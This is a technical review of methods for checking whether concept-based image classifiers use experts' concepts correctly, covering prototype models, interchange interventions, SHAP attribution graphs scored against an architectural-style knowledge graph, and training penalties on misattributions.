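With weak concept supervision, each model apparently developed its own code for the shapes. The fourth column shows that an ordinary intervention with true concept values would also have revealed this. But the exchange needs only images with class labels, so developers can use it when the test images have no concept labels.

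Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried to prevent private codes from forming. They trained one extractor with five inference layers at once, hiding a random fifth of the concept values from each layer, so the extractor gains little from a code that only one layer can use. In a second version, they continued training with a penalty on labels that depend heavily on unreliable concepts.

The method makes the codes easier to share, but it does not restore the concepts' meanings. At λ = 0.1, its two versions raised accuracy after an exchange from 26.1% to 48.6% and 50.5%. At λ = 0.01, they reached only 27.1% and 29.5%. Even at λ = 0.1, the predicted concepts agreed with just 62.3% of the concept labels. This is barely better than the 60% an extractor would get by always reporting every concept as absent, since each picture has four of the ten concepts.

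The exchange mainly tests for a private code, which is one form of the "other route". It is weaker evidence of correct grounding, because models that share a mistake will pass. All five bird extractors started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same species-wide labels. If they all inferred the colour of a hidden tail from the bird's head, their inference layers would still be interchangeable.

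The researchers therefore also tested whether an inference layer uses the identity of each concept or only the number of concepts present, by shuffling the concepts before passing them on. Accuracy on the birds fell from 98–100% with true concepts to about 0.5%, the level of guessing. This shows that the layer does not merely count concepts, but it may still give particular concepts the wrong weight.

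Comparing extractors on a single photograph can also reveal a doubtful concept. For a picture of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, two of the five extractors gave "grey legs" a probability near 0, two gave it one near 1, and one gave it 0.59. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, and the disagreement about the legs accounted for much of the uncertainty in that prediction.

### Inspecting what a concept has come to mean

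A more direct way to check grounding is to look at what turns a concept on. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that allows this. It cuts an image into parts and compares each part with a limited set of learned example pictures, called prototypes. A table lists each prototype's concepts, and an image part takes its concepts from the prototypes it resembles.

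Let *q*ⱼ be the probability that the model assigns to prototype *j* for a given part, and let πⱼ be the probability of "ogee arch" listed for that prototype. The predicted probability of an ogee arch is then

*p*(ogee arch) = Σⱼ *q*ⱼ · πⱼ

The model rounds the result to 0 or 1 before computing the label. A historian could read down such a model's table to find every picture that counts as an ogee arch. If one of them showed a trefoil, she would discover the swap that correcting concept values does not reveal.

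The prototypes might contain hidden information. To prevent this, the model turns each prototype into a picture and computes the prototype's internal values from that picture alone. Halfway through training, the researchers replace every prototype with the most similar part of a real training image, so that people see something realistic.

To test whether inspecting a model makes it possible to repair it, researchers trained one on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels. As a result, the model's table listed the wrong concepts for some prototypes, such as a 5 for a picture of a 1. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their entries in the table raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no such table to correct.

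The readable table reduced accuracy only slightly. On birds, the model identified 63.4% of the species, compared with 63.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and it was about as good at predicting concepts. On photographs of faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary model, and its label accuracy was one percentage point lower.

Inspection of this kind tests grounding. The design also helps meet the condition of no other route, because the model rounds its concept values and masks the rest of the image when it examines one part. Stonework beside a door therefore could not affect the value for an arch in another part. For birds, however, the researchers treated the whole photograph as a single part, so the mask hid nothing.

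A neural network between the photograph and the table still determines which prototype a part resembles, and its measure of similarity may differ from a historian's. She might approve every row of the table and still find that the model matches a particular ogee arch to the wrong prototype because of the lighting. Colamonaco and colleagues also acknowledge that more prototypes improve accuracy but give people more to check.

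### Interchange interventions

Atticus Geiger and several groups of co-authors have developed a stricter test, the interchange intervention. It requires an explicit algorithm for the expert's procedure and a mapping from each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the intervention using two inputs, a base and a source. The tester runs the network on the base but sets one part of the network to the value it would have for the source, then makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs match.

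In the driving task, the base might be a clear road and the source a road with a pedestrian but no red light. Copying the "pedestrian" value from the source into the base should change the answer from "go" to "stop". But if the extractor has swapped pedestrians and red lights, its "pedestrian" value for the source is 0, so the answer stays "go", which reveals the swap. An ordinary intervention would not reveal it, because setting "pedestrian" to 1 by hand does change the answer to "stop".

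Interchanges can also reveal whether information other than the expert's reasons affects the label. If two facades both have a pointed arch, exchanging their "pointed arch" values should not change either label. If the values are 0.9 and 0.7 and the difference encodes the style, the labels change. When a tester copies all the concept values from one facade to another, the second facade should get the first one's label. If it keeps its own label because the stone colour affects the output through a separate connection, the test reveals that connection.

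When the concept values are in fixed places, interchanges therefore check all three conditions at once, but only for the pairs of images that the tester tries. The tester also needs more from the expert than a list of typical elements, because such a list does not determine the style of every facade.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of what ordinary testing can miss. A network correctly computes a function for all four possible inputs. The algorithm it is compared with has two intermediate steps, and each step allows sixteen ordered pairs of base and source. The network's output matches the algorithm's in 26 of these 32 interchanges, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. Training on an interchange raised this accuracy to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers to the four inputs.

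Ordinary networks have no unit named "pedestrian", so a tester must first find which parts of the network correspond to the expert's steps. Often no separate group of units corresponds to a step, because a network spreads information across many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) handles this by rotating the space of a layer's values before exchanging any values, so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old units.

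Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The proposed algorithm first judges whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these two judgements in separate groups of units, but found them after rotating the network's activation space.

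### The objection from unrestricted mappings

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, and not only a rotation, interchange interventions can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. Passing the test would then be no evidence of how the network works. Yet there is no obvious reason to allow only rotations, since a network might store information in a more complicated form.

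The theorem assumes that the network solves the task and is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every possible output. The possible inputs must also be countable, as they are for text and digital images. Every layer then retains all the information in the input. An unrestricted mapping can use this information to compute the algorithm's answer after an interchange, then set internal values that make the network give that answer. The mapping can therefore produce a match whether or not the network was already carrying out the algorithm's steps.

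Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model had to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. With a complex mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, an untrained network reached more than 80%. Accuracy with linear mappings, which include rotations, followed the language model's progress more closely and came near 100% only once the model was fully trained.

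The complex mappings had low interchange intervention accuracy when the test sentences contained different names from the sentences used to learn the mappings. Tests on new sentences with familiar names did not reveal this problem.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the mapping is very complicated, because the mapping still lets someone control the output as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untried inputs, and that a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do so. They think this gives some justification for linear mappings, but they expect some networks to need more complicated ones.

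The objection matters most for networks without named concepts. The design of a concept bottleneck model fixes the mapping in advance, so the unit labelled "pointed arch" has to correspond to the expert's concept of a pointed arch. Searching for a better mapping could even hide a fault. In the driving network with swapped concepts, a tester would get a perfect match by mapping "pedestrian" to the unit labelled "red light" and "red light" to the unit labelled "pedestrian". The network would then count as following the expert's algorithm, but its users would still read the wrong reasons.

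### Whether the concepts help people decide

One argument for concept models is that people can use the concepts to catch a model's mistakes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Of these, 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and 342 distinguished two species of sparrow by features such as a striped chest. Each model had six concepts, and the researchers had trained its inference layer separately on the true concept values.

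Participants judged ten items each. Chance determined whether they worked alone, saw the model's label, saw its concepts as well, or could also edit the concepts and watch the label change. The model was right on eight of the ten items. These are the percentages that the participants judged correctly:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
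| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

All three kinds of support were significantly better than none for emails, but only the two with concepts were significantly better for sparrows. The three kinds of support did not differ significantly from one another in overall accuracy in either task. When the email model was wrong, however, people who could see its concepts but not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

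About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (*p* = 0.049). This is the main evidence that editing helps, but it is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because the people who chose to edit may have been more attentive to begin with. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains the whole result, since excluding the same kind of participant made no comparable difference for emails.

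The study does not test any of the three conditions for alignment, but participants checked the model's concepts on individual items. The researchers had chosen sparrow photographs in which all six features were visible, yet participants changed only 33% of the wrongly detected concepts, along with 5% of the correct ones. With emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept such as "time pressure" applies, they changed 22% and 9%. Accuracy on sparrows was 88% when people had edited at least one concept and 79% when they had not, while for emails there was no significant difference.

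People who edited concepts also gave the model slightly lower ratings than people who saw only its label, when asked whether it could do better than a novice. Their median rating was 4 instead of 5 for sparrows, and 3.5 instead of 4 for emails. Bogani and colleagues suspect that seeing wrongly detected concepts reduced people's trust. The model was wrong about one item in five, so slightly less trust may have been reasonable.

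## Scoring a model's attributions against an expert's knowledge graph

The historians behind MonuMAI supplied a list of typical elements, which is much less than an interchange intervention requires. X-NeSyL, the method that EXPLANet belongs to, needs only this list to check how the inference layer uses the elements. For each facade, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compute how much each element raised or lowered the predicted probability of each style. They turn these attributions into a graph and count the differences between it and the expert graph.

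### Dividing a prediction among the elements

The attributions come from SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. In EXPLANet, the players are the fourteen elements and the winnings are the predicted probability of a style.

Suppose a classifier looks only for pointed and ogee arches. Without any information about a facade, it gives Gothic a probability of 0.2, its average over other photographs. The probability rises to 0.6 with only the pointed arch, 0.4 with only the ogee arch, and 0.9 with both. The pointed arch therefore adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The ogee arch adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values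 add up to 0.7, the difference between the prediction of 0.9 and the average of 0.2.

With *n* elements, the Shapley value of element *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *u*(*S* with *j*) − *u*(*S*) ], over all sets *S* of elements that leave out *j*

Here |*S*| is the number of elements in *S*, and *u*(*S*) is the model's average output when the elements in *S* keep their values from this facade and the others take values from a sample of background facades. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the elements in *S* come before *j*.

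Fourteen elements form 16,384 sets. Kernel SHAP saves time by working with a sample of them. For each set, it builds artificial lists of fourteen numbers, copying the entries in the set from the facade and the rest from background facades, and runs the inference layer on them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which elements were in the set. The coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values, provided that the fit gives each set of *s* elements the weight

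(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *s*) · *s* · (*n* − *s*) ]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of sets of that size. A set of one or thirteen elements then counts 924 times as much as a set of seven, because it shows most directly what one element does alone or what happens when only one is missing. The empty set and the full set have no weight in this formula, and the fit has to match them exactly. If the sample contains every set, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

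### From attributions to a graph

A program turns these numbers into a SHAP attribution graph. It treats an element as present if its entry in *v*, the list of summed confidences, is above 0.05. It links an element to a style if the element is present and its attribution is positive, or if the element is absent and its attribution is negative. The second rule makes sense because a network that lowers the probability of Gothic when a pointed arch is missing is treating pointed arches as a sign of Gothic.

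Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues print the attributions for the facade with 1.35 for rounded arches and 0.2 for trefoil arches. Six of the fourteen elements have attributions of 0 for every style. These are the other eight, with the links that follow from the rule:

| Element | Entry in *v* | Hispanic-Muslim | Gothic | Renaissance | Baroque | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe arch | 0 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Hispanic-Muslim |
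| Pointed arch | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 | Gothic |
| Ogee arch | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | Gothic |
| Trefoil arch | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | **Renaissance** |
| Triangular pediment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | – |
| Rounded arch | 1.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | Baroque |
| Broken pediment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.16 | Baroque |
| Solomonic column | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | – |

Five of the six links agree with the historians. The link from trefoil arch to Renaissance contradicts them, because they consider trefoil arches typical only of Gothic.

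The SHAP GED score compares this graph with the part of the expert graph that covers the same elements. GED stands for graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another. That part of the expert graph has seven links. The attribution graph has five of them but lacks the links from trefoil arch to Gothic and from rounded arch to Renaissance. It also has one wrong link, so the full edit distance would be 3. Counting only wrong links gives 1.

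The paper's description leaves some doubt about which number is meant. It defines the score as a graph edit distance, but then says this basically means "counting the number of 'wrong' edges", those for parts that should not be there. That explanation favours 1. So do the low averages in the results, since counting missing links would quickly raise the score of a network that links rounded arches or doorways to only one of their two styles.

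Before any correction, EXPLANet scored 0.93 on MonuMAI with Faster R-CNN and 0.86 with RetinaNet. On PASCAL-Part, the scores were 0.45 and 0.59 respectively. Lower is better, and on each data set the more accurate version had the better score. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues find it reasonable that accuracy and the score go together, but two versions per data set are very little evidence for this. If the score is an average over the 218 or so test photographs, the difference on MonuMAI is about fifteen links in total.

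The scores are hard to judge without a baseline. Of the 56 pairs of element and style in the expert graph, 39 have the entry −1, so links placed at random would be wrong 70% of the time. The network does well by that standard, since six random links would include about four wrong ones, compared with one on the facade in the table. The PASCAL-Part scores need their own baseline, because that data set has 20 classes and 44 kinds of part, and its photographs may produce more or fewer links.

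### Faults that the score misses

The score depends only on the signs of the attributions, not their sizes. On the facade in the table, the one wrong link comes from an attribution of 0.04 and an arch detected with a summed confidence of 0.2. An attribution of 0.4 from an unmistakable arch would count the same. With a detection threshold of 0.25, the arch on this facade would count as absent and the wrong link would disappear.

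The score does not depend on the sizes of the attributions, so a classifier can weigh the elements badly and still score well. For example, the fixed rule that sums each style's typical elements mislabels 45% of the facades, but it should produce few wrong links because an element can add only to the styles that the experts link it with.

The graph also leaves out much of how the network reached its answer. The Renaissance attributions in the table add up to 0.38, so the network gives Renaissance a probability 0.38 above its average. If that average is close to the style's share of the collection, which is 22 or 23%, the probability is about 0.6 and Renaissance is the network's answer. Absent elements, mainly the broken pediment, contribute 0.34 of the 0.38. The rounded arch, the clearest element on the facade and typical of Renaissance, contributes nothing. The network reaches Renaissance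 almost entirely by elimination, but none of this affects the score because an absent element with a positive attribution produces no link in the graph.

The invented classifier that ignores the three Gothic arches also works by elimination. The arches have attributions of zero, so they never enter its attribution graph. The other eleven elements are linked only to "not Gothic", as they should be. The classifier has a perfect score of 0, even if missing links count, because the comparison covers only elements in the attribution graph. A classifier that gave the same answer for every photograph would also have a perfect score, since all its attributions would be zero.

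Classifiers can also lose points for reasoning correctly. The program decides whether an element is present by comparing its entry with 0.05, but SHAP compares the entry with the background facades. These must contain some of the missing elements, because some absent elements in the table have nonzero attributions. Suppose the background facades have 0.8 lintelled doorways on average, roughly the rate at which the experts marked them, and a classifier lowers its Gothic score by 0.1 for each doorway. If a facade's only doorway is detected with confidence 0.3, its entry is below that average, and the doorway's attribution for Gothic is −0.1 × (0.3 − 0.8) = +0.05. The program counts the doorway as present, links it to Gothic and records an error, although the classifier treats doorways as evidence against Gothic, in agreement with the expert graph.

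The score cannot test grounding, because the calculation starts from the detector's output. If a detector swaps ogee and trefoil arches, both names are still linked to Gothic, and the attribution graph still matches the expert graph. A detector error could also produce a wrong link. The trefoil arch in the table may be a shadow or carving that the detector took for an arch, and the inference layer may have learned that such weak detections are common on Renaissance facades. That would be both a detector error and a case of leakage, but it would appear in the score as an error in how the model uses trefoil arches.

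### Limits of attribution methods

A historian who sees a link from trefoil arch to Renaissance will probably think that more evidence of a trefoil arch would make the network more confident of Renaissance. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions such as SHAP's do not in general support this kind of conclusion.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background examples. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

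The difficulty appears even in a model with a single feature. Suppose a network's only input is the summed confidence of rounded arches, which is 1 on this facade. The network gives Baroque a probability of 0.5 here and 0.3 on average across background facades, so completeness fixes the attribution at +0.2. The attribution is the same whether the probability is still rising at a confidence of 1 or peaked at a confidence of 0.8 and is now falling. It therefore doesn't show whether a slightly higher confidence would raise or lower the probability.

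Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to models with many features. They consider a user who relies only on attributions to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near an example, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature, or whether it depends on the feature at all. A user who guesses can recognise one behaviour more often only by missing the other more often. Their theorem shows that, in the worst case over possible models, no way of reading the attributions does better than such guessing.

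The result holds only if the feature can vary around its current value and the background includes values outside the range in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the example with many different behaviours further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last requirement, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

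EXPLANet's summed confidences can vary continuously, as the theorem requires, but its inference layer has only eleven intermediate units and may not be rich enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network's attributions are misleading. However, Bilodeau and colleagues found that complete and linear methods can also fail on average, in calculations with simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets. These methods often did worse than the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature.

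Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the question precisely and running the model many times with changed inputs. This is easy for an inference layer with fourteen inputs. To find out whether the trefoil arch counts towards Renaissance on this facade, one can change its entry from 0.2 to 0, or to 1, and see how the probability changes. Testing every element this way takes a few dozen runs of a very small network, fewer than Kernel SHAP normally needs. The results would show each effect's size as well as its direction.

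The readable weights in the classifier by Bennetot and colleagues make even these runs unnecessary.

### Whether experts have judged the scores

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues intend SHAP GED for end users and art historians. In their two main studies, they vary the training procedure and the detector but do not ask historians whether they think a network that scores 0.86 reasons better than one that scores 0.93. The historians' judgement enters only through the boxes and the graph, which both predate the networks.

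It would be useful to ask experts about the attributions directly, because the graph is only a rough record of their opinions. A historian who knows of Gothic churches with rounded doorways might not mind a model counting a rounded arch slightly towards Gothic, but she might object strongly to it choosing Renaissance by elimination. The score penalises the use of the arch and ignores the elimination. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano review symbolic explanation methods for neural networks from January 2017 to June 2025 and find that researchers evaluate them in very different ways and seldom with human subjects.

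### Comparisons with known biology

Researchers still compare attributions with expert knowledge, now often in fields where that knowledge is more extensive and less certain than a list of fourteen elements. In *GRAFT*, Serna-Aguilera, Jindal and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict five traits of thale cress, a plant that biologists use as a model organism, from the activity of its genes. The traits included leaf area, flower stalk height and the temperature difference between a leaf and its surroundings.

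Before running any model, the researchers listed the biological functions relevant to each trait, using the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of which genes contribute to which functions. For each trait, they then used SHAP to rank the genes by importance, checked which functions were unusually common among the top-ranked genes, and calculated what share of the listed functions had been recovered. Fixing the list in advance prevented them from fitting a biological explanation to whichever genes ranked highest.

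Serna-Aguilera and colleagues compared plain networks with networks that connect genes active in the same samples and networks that group genes by their functions in the Gene Ontology. For leaf temperature, a plain network had the smallest prediction error, 0.942, against 0.987 to 0.994 for the networks with functional groups. But the plain network's top 200 genes recovered none of the listed functions, while those of the networks with functional groups recovered 11.5% on average. The researchers conclude that a network can predict more accurately than another and still give worse explanations.

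This comparison favours the networks with functional groups, since the groups and the list of relevant functions come from the same catalogue. A network that passes information between genes with a shared function will tend to rank them together, whether or not it has learned anything about the trait. The researchers therefore also compared the top 1,024 genes with those that a separate statistical analysis had found to differ in activity between the four genetic lines of plants. One network with functional groups had an overlap far greater than chance for every trait (*p*-values from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²⁸). Another, which received the same inputs and groups and had similar prediction errors, had an overlap no greater than chance. Building expert knowledge into the architecture was not enough to make the explanations agree with the independent evidence.

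All these results come from 23 plants. The prediction errors are close to 1 for traits measured in different units, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the traits to a standard deviation of 1. In that case, predicting the average for every plant would have done about as well, and the attributions explain predictions that contain little information about the traits. The best average recovery of listed functions, for any trait and number of genes, was only 12.4%.

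Medical researchers have used attributions to draw conclusions as well as to check models. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's result for patient survival. But a Shapley value is an average. If a criterion improves the result by 0.3 when applied alone and worsens it by 0.3 when applied after another criterion, its value is zero, although it matters in both cases.

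*Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers* (2022) applies Shapley values to a classifier that uses brain connections to distinguish patients with autism spectrum disorder from a control group. A few patterns of connections were enough to explain the classifications. A short explanation is easier for a neurologist to check, but its length doesn't affect whether she would accept those patterns as signs of autism.

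A study of educational software shows why agreement with an expert should not be the only check on a model's attributions. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) predicted whether students would answer their next question correctly from thirteen features, such as past accuracy and the difficulty of the skill. They ranked the features with SHAP, then tested the ranking by removing the top features, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it became. Removing these features reduced performance more than removing random ones, but two simpler ranking methods did about as well as SHAP on this test.

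The test also exposed a mistake in an early version of the data. To measure a skill's difficulty without using the answer being predicted, the researchers had averaged all the other answers for that skill. If 70 of 100 answers were correct, the average of the others was 69/99 for a correct answer and 70/99 for a wrong one, so the feature revealed the answer. The model memorised this pattern, and skill difficulty rose to 36% of the total SHAP importance. A teacher comparing the ranking with her own experience would probably have approved, since difficult skills lead to more wrong answers. The removal test failed until the researchers corrected the feature.

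## Training penalties on attributions that contradict the expert

If a network counts a trefoil arch as evidence of Renaissance style, further training might correct it. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues attempt this with SHAP-Backprop, which compares attributions with the expert graph, as the SHAP GED score does, but during training. It is one of a family of methods that let an expert correct a network's reasons as well as its answers.

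### How SHAP-Backprop changes the training

For each training photograph, a program computes how much every element raised or lowered the probability of the photograph's true style. It then applies the misattribution function:

βⱼ = max(0, −KGₖⱼ · Sₖⱼ)

Here *k* is the true style, KGₖⱼ is the graph's entry for that style and element *j*, and Sₖⱼ is the element's SHAP attribution. β is 0 if the attribution and the graph's entry have the same sign, and equals the size of the attribution if they have opposite signs. On a Renaissance facade, a trefoil arch with an attribution of 0.04 for Renaissance has β = −(−1) · 0.04 = 0.04. The procedure ignores the attributions of elements that the detector did not find.

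The program converts β into a weight, using one of two formulas:

linear weight = 1 + *h*β

exponential weight = e^(*h*β)

The constant *h* sets the strength of the penalty and is 1 in the experiments. Both weights are 1 when β is 0 and grow with β. In the box-level version, the program multiplies each box's loss by the weight of the element the detector identifies in that box. In the image-level version, every box gets the largest weight of any element in the photograph.

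Faster R-CNN, the detector in these experiments, has one loss for proposing regions that may contain something and another for naming and positioning the boxes. The weights affect only the second:

detector loss = region proposal loss + Σ weight · box loss, over all boxes in all training photographs

In SHAP-Backprop, the researchers alternate between training the detector and the inference layer instead of finishing one before starting the other. In every pass through the photographs, they train an inference layer on the detector's current output, compute the inference layer's attributions, and use weights derived from them to train the detector.

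This is an odd way to correct the fault, because the attributions describe how the inference layer uses the elements, while the weights change only how the detector learns. The inference layer keeps its ordinary loss, which does not depend on the graph. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues reason that a wrong attribution may come from an element that the detector repeatedly misidentifies. They mention penalising the inference layer as another possibility but did not try it.

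If the trefoil arch on the Renaissance facade is actually a shadow, the heavier loss helps by training the detector not to detect an arch there, which removes a false clue from the inference layer's input. But if the facade has kept a real trefoil arch from an older building, the heavier loss trains the detector to detect it with more confidence. The inference layer then gets clearer evidence that trefoil arches occur on Renaissance facades, and nothing in its own loss trains it to disregard them.

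The procedure also does not correct reasoning by elimination, although absent elements supplied most of the support for Renaissance on the facade whose attributions the researchers published. The program uses only the attributions for the true style, so the trefoil arch on that facade gets a weight of 1.04 if the facade is actually Renaissance, and every weight is 1 if it is any other style.

### Results with and without the penalty

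Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compared four versions of SHAP-Backprop with ordinary training on both their data sets. Higher is better for detection (naming and locating elements, out of 100) and accuracy (per cent), while lower is better for SHAP GED.

| Training | MonuMAI: detection | MonuMAI: accuracy | MonuMAI: SHAP GED | PASCAL-Part: detection | PASCAL-Part: accuracy | PASCAL-Part: SHAP GED |
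|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 86.8 | 0.93 | 36.5 | 82.4 | 0.45 |
| Linear, per box | 42.4 | 86.3 | 0.69 | 33.0 | 79.7 | 0.65 |
| Exponential, per box | 42.3 | 88.6 | 1.16 | 32.0 | 81.0 | 0.55 |
| Linear, per image | 41.9 | 87.2 | 0.55 | 33.4 | 80.3 | 0.42 |
| Exponential, per image | 44.2 | 88.6 | 1.09 | 34.0 | 82.7 | 0.56 |

The researchers conclude that the method improves interpretability, and they recommend linear weights per image, which had the best score on both data sets. On MonuMAI, this version lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.55 (lower is better), but exponential weights gave a worse score than no penalty. Accuracy hardly changed, ranging from 189 to 194 correct answers on 219 test photographs. On PASCAL-Part, linear weights per image improved the score by only 0.03, the other three versions worsened it, and detection fell in all four.

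Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the advantage of linear weights to the score, which counts every wrong link equally, whereas exponential weights concentrate on extremely wrong attributions. This would make sense if β were often large, but the two formulas give nearly the same weights when β is small. The largest attribution in the printed example is 0.16, for which the linear weight would be 1.16 and the exponential weight 1.17. Even this overstates the difference, because the attributions of that size belong to absent elements. For the trefoil arch, the weights are 1.040 and 1.041. The weights differ by 10% only when β reaches about 0.5, where a single element has shifted the probability of the true style by 50 percentage points in the wrong direction.

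On MonuMAI, the exponential weights scored 0.47 worse than the linear ones per box and 0.54 worse per image. Both gaps are larger than the best improvement over ordinary training, which was 0.38. If two nearly identical procedures can differ this much, the improvement may also be due to chance. The researchers report no repeated runs or measure of spread, but they mention "instabilities" and note that the SHAP values depend on a random sample of reference examples. The four versions average 0.87 on MonuMAI, against 0.93 for ordinary training, and about 0.55 on PASCAL-Part, against 0.45.

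Attributions may have been larger during training than in the one printed example, and the choice of formula could then have had a real effect. Training each version several times from different random starting points would show how much of the difference is noise.

### One label for human and animal legs

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the disappointing results on PASCAL-Part to its labels. The label "leg", for example, applies to people, birds, cats, dogs, sheep, horses and cows. Suppose a photograph shows a person, and the detector wrongly finds a sheep's legs in the background. If "leg" then raises the probability of "person", the attribution matches the graph, so β is 0 and the false detection gets no extra weight. The researchers suggest separate labels for human and animal legs. "Wheel" has the same problem because it covers aeroplanes, bicycles, cars, motorbikes and buses.

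Better labels would solve only part of the problem. If the detector mistakes a shadow on a Gothic facade for a trefoil arch, the false detection raises the probability of Gothic. This agrees with the graph, so β is again 0. The procedure therefore does not give extra weight to detection errors that support the correct style.

The shared labels also don't explain why detection got worse. A weight of 1 leaves a box's loss unchanged, so the penalty should have been harmless where it failed to catch an error. Weights above 1 may have been common and disturbed the detector's training. Only 104 of the 880 part-object pairs in the PASCAL-Part graph count as typical, so a positive attribution for any of the other 776 raises a weight.

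### Penalising sensitivity to irrelevant inputs

An older method puts the penalty on the network's sensitivity to its inputs. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from marks that an expert makes on the training examples. The mark *A*ₙd is 1 if input number *d*, such as a pixel, should not matter for example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The training loss is

label loss + λ₁ · Σ ( *A*ₙd · ∂/∂*x*ₙd Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ )² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

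where the first sum runs over all examples and inputs, *p*ₙₖ is the probability of class *k* for example *n*, and θ stands for the network's weights. The derivative ∂/∂*x*ₙd is the gradient for a single input. If the sum of log probabilities changes at a rate of 0.02 per unit of brightness in a marked pixel, and λ₁ is 1,000, that pixel adds 1,000 · 0.02² = 0.4 to the loss. The last term is a standard one that keeps the network's weights small.

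Training can lower the middle term only by making the output less sensitive to the marked inputs at the training examples. SHAP-Backprop has no such term, because it only rescales a loss that measures something other than this sensitivity.

Ross and colleagues penalized large gradients at inputs an expert had marked irrelevant. They considered requiring large gradients at relevant inputs instead, but decided against it because a confident network should have small gradients even at relevant inputs, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients ought to be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked inputs because an expert's marks may be imprecise.

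The researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner of each picture. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network was 55% accurate on the test pictures, compared with 96% when trained and tested on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, a network trained with the penalty was as accurate as the ordinary network on plain digits. In a second test, the researchers appended measurements of iris flowers to medical data on breast tumours, so that both predicted the label. An ordinary network was 92% accurate with the flower measurements and 81% without them. A network trained with the penalty did almost equally well with or without them.

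A third experiment shows that the penalty can determine which of two rules a network learns when both fit the data equally well. Small coloured pictures belonged to the first class if their four corners had the same colour and three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Pictures in the second class met neither condition. Networks always learned the corner rule unless the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, in which case they learned the top-row rule. The researchers had to mark about 5% of the examples, or only 50 examples if every small batch of training data included some of the marked ones.

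The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers usually set such constants by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading cue, the comparison favours a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the penalty and the label loss are about the same size. With a much stronger penalty, the network does no better than guessing.

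An expert may not know in advance which inputs are irrelevant. In that case, the researchers train a network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, and train another network that must avoid them. Repeating this gives several accurate networks that use different evidence, and the expert can choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network was already as accurate as one trained on plain digits, although no expert had marked the squares as irrelevant. By the last round, some networks were using the squares again.

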